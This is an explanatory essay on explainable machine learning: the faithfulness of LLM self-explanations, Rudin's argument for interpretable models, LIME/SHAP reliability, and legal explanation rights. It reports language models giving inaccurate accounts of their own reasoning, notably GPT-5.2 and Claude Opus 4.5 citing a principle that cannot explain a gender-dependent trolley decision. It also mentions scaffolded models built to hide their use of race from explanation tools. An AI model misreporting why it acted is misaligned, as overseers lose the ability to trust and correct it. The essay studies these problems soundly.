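Planted hints show what a model leaves out, but not whether the rest of its explanation is useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted that model's answer to a second case that differed in one or two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

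The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Some unfaithfulness comes from models answering the same question inconsistently, but this inconsistency explained less than half of the shortfall in the two models Mayne and colleagues checked.

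An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors get the next case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle sounds reasonable, but it can't explain the decision to swerve.

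The result is encouraging, but better predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem applies here too, since an explanation that names a permitted stand-in, a feature correlated with the forbidden one, can predict decisions just as well as an explanation that names the forbidden feature itself. Mayne and colleagues' test is stricter than an ordinary fidelity test because changing only one or two features often separates a feature from its stand-ins, as swapping the genders did.

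They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. By their figures, the replacement still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. They attribute the remaining advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 points on their score, to the model's knowledge of itself. A user could therefore get most of the benefit without the model having any insight into itself, though the reasons given may well be true of both models.

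The benefit varied widely by subject, with an average score of 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. When models predicted income, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not. This is some evidence that models do not systematically conceal social bias, at least when they have no clear incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average score does not guarantee anything about the worst cases, which matter most in medicine or criminal justice.

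A stricter standard is whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, tested this by having a model generate other inputs that fit its explanation. They found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models were not much better. This is consistent with the gains in prediction, because an explanation can improve a guess and still omit much of what determined the answer.

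#### Training models to disclose influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to explain their answers more faithfully. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change a model's answer about the person's motive. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for not mentioning it otherwise.

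The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset the model had not trained on. Training models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their answer worked about as well on that question, but those models still had trouble mentioning the same influences in their explanations.

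The improvement did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Training Llama on inserted words helped somewhat with user opinions, but training it on user opinions did not help with inserted words. Qwen showed no benefit in either direction. Training on known influences therefore does not ensure that a model will disclose one its developers have not thought to test.

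## What a trustworthy explanation would require

### Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist whose view came up in the episode, had made her case on the same podcast ten months earlier, in TWIML AI's *The Problem with Black Boxes with Cynthia Rudin* (2019). Rudin (2018) gives the full argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starting from the premise that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every possible input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its reader can't tell when it is wrong.

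An explanation can also name the wrong factors. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after controlling for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, the explanation named a feature that the model does not use, which is the reverse of what happened in the bail study.

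This premise is sound for explanations that imitate a whole model, but an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. Rudin accepts this in passing when she describes a neural network that had learned to read the word "portable" on X-rays. She says that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed the problem.

Rudin's second premise is that interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, where each column means something by itself, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules does about as well on the Broward County records. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, though,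 because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

Credit data provide better evidence. Rudin and Barnett, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, report that a decision tree with seven endpoints was right 72% of the time on about 10,000 credit records, against 73% for the best black box. Lakkaraju's group published similar results in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). They trained several models to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant high-risk. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, was right 84% of the time, the same as a neural network. On the German Credit dataset, it was right 74% of the time, against 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best model.

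Rudin gives a reason for this in an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Outcomes such as rearrest or default are noisy, so the data can't show that a complicated pattern is better than a simple one, and many different models fit about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film, and a large set is likely to include a simple model. She and her collaborators have proved versions of this under general conditions. The argument depends on noise, so it applies less to tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

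Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She suggests a law forbidding black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that explaining a black box can't provide. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a form with 130 factors, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

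She admits that good interpretable models take more effort and computing power, that many organisations lack the staff to build them, and that companies make money from secrecy. In the 2026 interview she accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as in outlining organs on a scan. She also says nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable.

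In her teaching slides, Lakkaraju cites Rudin and gives nearly the same advice, that anyone who can build a sufficiently accurate interpretable model should do so. She reserves post hoc explanations for cases where an interpretable model would be less accurate, where there is too little data to build a new model, or where the only model available is proprietary.

The main dispute is about how often a good interpretable model is available, and for the tabular data used in lending and bail, the evidence favours Rudin. Scarce data is a weak objection to her view because simple models usually need less data, although someone with no data can't train any model. The strongest objection is that some models are proprietary, and a judge can't replace the score that the court has bought. Rudin would change what courts may buy, but that doesn't help the judge in the meantime. People may most need explanations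 of proprietary models, but those explanations may also be the least trustworthy, because the owner of a secret model has the most reason to mislead.

### Stability and stated uncertainty

Much of Lakkaraju's later work tries to make post hoc explanations more reliable. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, try to avoid explanations that match a model perfectly but name the wrong feature. Their method, ROPE, looks for the simple model E that minimises the average, over real cases x, of

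max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Here B is the black box, δ is a limited change to a few features, and the loss measures how far E and B disagree. The maximum is the loss under the change for which the explanation does worst. In the town where postcode and ethnicity always match, an explanation based on postcode would score badly, because some δ changes the postcode but not the ethnicity.

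To test ROPE, they explained neural networks using data from one place, then measured the explanations' fidelity there and in a second place. They compared two states for bail, two school districts for graduation and two counties for diabetes. MUSE is the rule-based method from the bail study, and the ROPE figures are for the version that uses several sets of rules.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | MUSE | ROPE |
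|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 79% → 64% | 76% → 66% | 75% → 59% | 82% → 77% |
| Graduation | 68% → 57% | 67% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 73% → 71% |
| Diabetes | 81% → 69% | 83% → 68% | 79% → 61% | 84% → 78% |

ROPE lost much less fidelity than the others. The comparison put LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage because it used a few of their explanations to represent the whole population, and they normally explain one prediction at a time. In a separate test, Lakkaraju and colleagues added a little noise to the data and rebuilt each explanation. ROPE's original and rebuilt explanations were 18% to 21% more similar to each other than those of the other methods.

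Even ROPE's best explanation did not match the network's predictions for 22% of people in the new place, an error rate of the kind Rudin objects to. The changes δ also create artificial inputs, many of which a scaffolded classifier could probably recognise.

LIME can give different explanations for the same input because it draws its perturbations at random. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each feature's score with a 95% interval. For one COMPAS defendant, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped so much that no feature clearly ranked first. With 2,000 perturbations, they were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

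The user can choose the width W of the interval. After S trial perturbations, the number still needed is about

4s² / [π̄ (W/z)²] − S

where s² measures the error of the linear fit so far, π̄ is the average weight of the trial perturbations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Halving the width therefore takes about four times as many perturbations in total. For images of a handwritten 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the certainty required. The new methods were 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP on average, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German Credit.

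Slack and colleagues found that the intervals contained the true score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP, close to the intended 95%. But the "true" score was the one the same method gave with 10,000 perturbations. The interval therefore shows how far LIME's score might move with more sampling, and a narrow one does not mean the explanation is faithful. If a scaffold hides a model's use of race, more perturbations will only narrow BayesLIME's interval around a score that makes race look unimportant. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are probably still vulnerable to that attack.

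### When explanation methods disagree

A user who doubts one explanation can ask for another, but the two may disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

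The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but not their exact scores. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If they share three of their top five, feature agreement is 0.6. Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both in the two explanations. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

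"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes. On a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but the pixel rankings of two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001. Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, partly because COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

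In a separate online study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said that one explanation fit their intuition better, which is how people come to trust a plausible but misleading explanation. The paper also reports that 86% of responses, from only 12 of 14 people, described either using an arbitrary rule to settle disagreements in their own work or having no way to settle them.

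LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since the same decoy could fool both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but the explanations could still agree on the wrong features.

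Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that disagreement between explanations is more serious when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. A lender accused of discrimination could try several methods and settings, then hand over the explanation that looks best. The applicant would have no agreed standard for rejecting it. Unlike scaffolding, this requires no change to the model, and the lender doesn't have to falsify anything.

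### Testing explanations against known answers

One way to choose between explanation methods is to test them on models whose workings are known. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) did this with logistic regression, comparing each explanation with the model's coefficients. The table gives their results for HELOC, the credit data on which Rudin and Barnett's small tree did well. The last column shows how much the prediction changed when they altered the features each explanation ranked highest.

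| Method | Agreement with the model's top features | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 |

SHAP did little better than random scores, but the test is unfair. In a model of this kind, a feature's SHAP score is roughly its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a score near zero for income, however large the coefficient is. The gradient is proportional to the coefficients, so it was almost certain to do well.

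Models with known answers are also simpler than the black boxes that people need explained. Agarwal and colleagues generated artificial data to get known answers for more complex models, but they had to make the features independent. Otherwise, a model could reach the right predictions through a correlated stand-in, and a correct explanation of that model would look wrong. Real data on lending or bail contains many such stand-ins.

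SHAP's poor result does matter to someone who wants to know what would change a decision. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from debt alone, and it gives an applicant a risk of 60% when the average is 40%. SHAP must give debt a score of +20 points, because the scores have to add up to the difference. But the score doesn't show whether paying off some debt would lower the predicted risk. It would if the risk is still rising at the applicant's level of debt, but if the risk peaked at a lower level, paying some off could raise it.

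*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for SHAP's additivity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such scores can't reliably show whether the output rises or falls with a feature near a given input, or whether it reacts to the feature at all. For any test based on the scores, the worst-case rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

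This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, including in tests on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, but those describe only a small neighbourhood of the input. For questions about a particular change, the researchers recommend querying the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether less debt would help can lower the figure and see what the model returns. This is simpler than SHAP and answers the applicant's question, provided the owner allows such queries and hasn't built the model to recognise them.

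*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. In the earlier example, a joint score for income and debt would have shown the 0.2 that came from their combination. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against reading scores as causal effects, because most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution and the assumptions needed for a causal reading rarely hold.

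### Changing the model so that explanations fit it

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) instead alter the model itself. In an earlier workshop version, they called the resulting explanations "verifiable". Suppose a model labels a photograph as a camel. To check whether the sky mattered, a user can paint it grey. But the model may not have been trained on images with such a grey patch, so its answer may change even if the sky had no effect on the original label.

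Bhalla and colleagues' method, DiET, trains a copy of the model to ignore such erasures. It looks for the smallest part of each image that preserves the prediction when the rest is blanked out. It then adjusts the copy so that its output stays the same on the blanked image and close to the original model's output on the full one. It repeats these steps because nobody knows in advance which parts are irrelevant. In tests on images, the adjusted models stayed close to the originals, and their explanations largely matched the parts the researchers had reason to regard as correct.

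They also prove that this kind of explanation finds exactly the informative parts of the input if the model is the best possible predictor and those parts do not duplicate one another. Postcode and ethnicity do not meet the second condition, so DiET is not guaranteed to catch that substitution.

DiET also needs access to the model's internals, and it explains the adjusted copy, so the owner would have to deploy that copy. This gives up the main advantage of post hoc methods, which is that they work on a model as it stands. DiET is closer to Rudin's position because it changes the model to make it easier to explain.

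### Legal rights to an explanation

In 2018 Rudin doubted whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk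 AI systems played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and of the decision's main elements. Under the 2024 text, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, but that chapter also defines which systems count as high-risk. An explanation that merely sounds plausible would not meet the court's standard, and Lakkaraju's slides describe explainability as a fragile technology that is still being researched.
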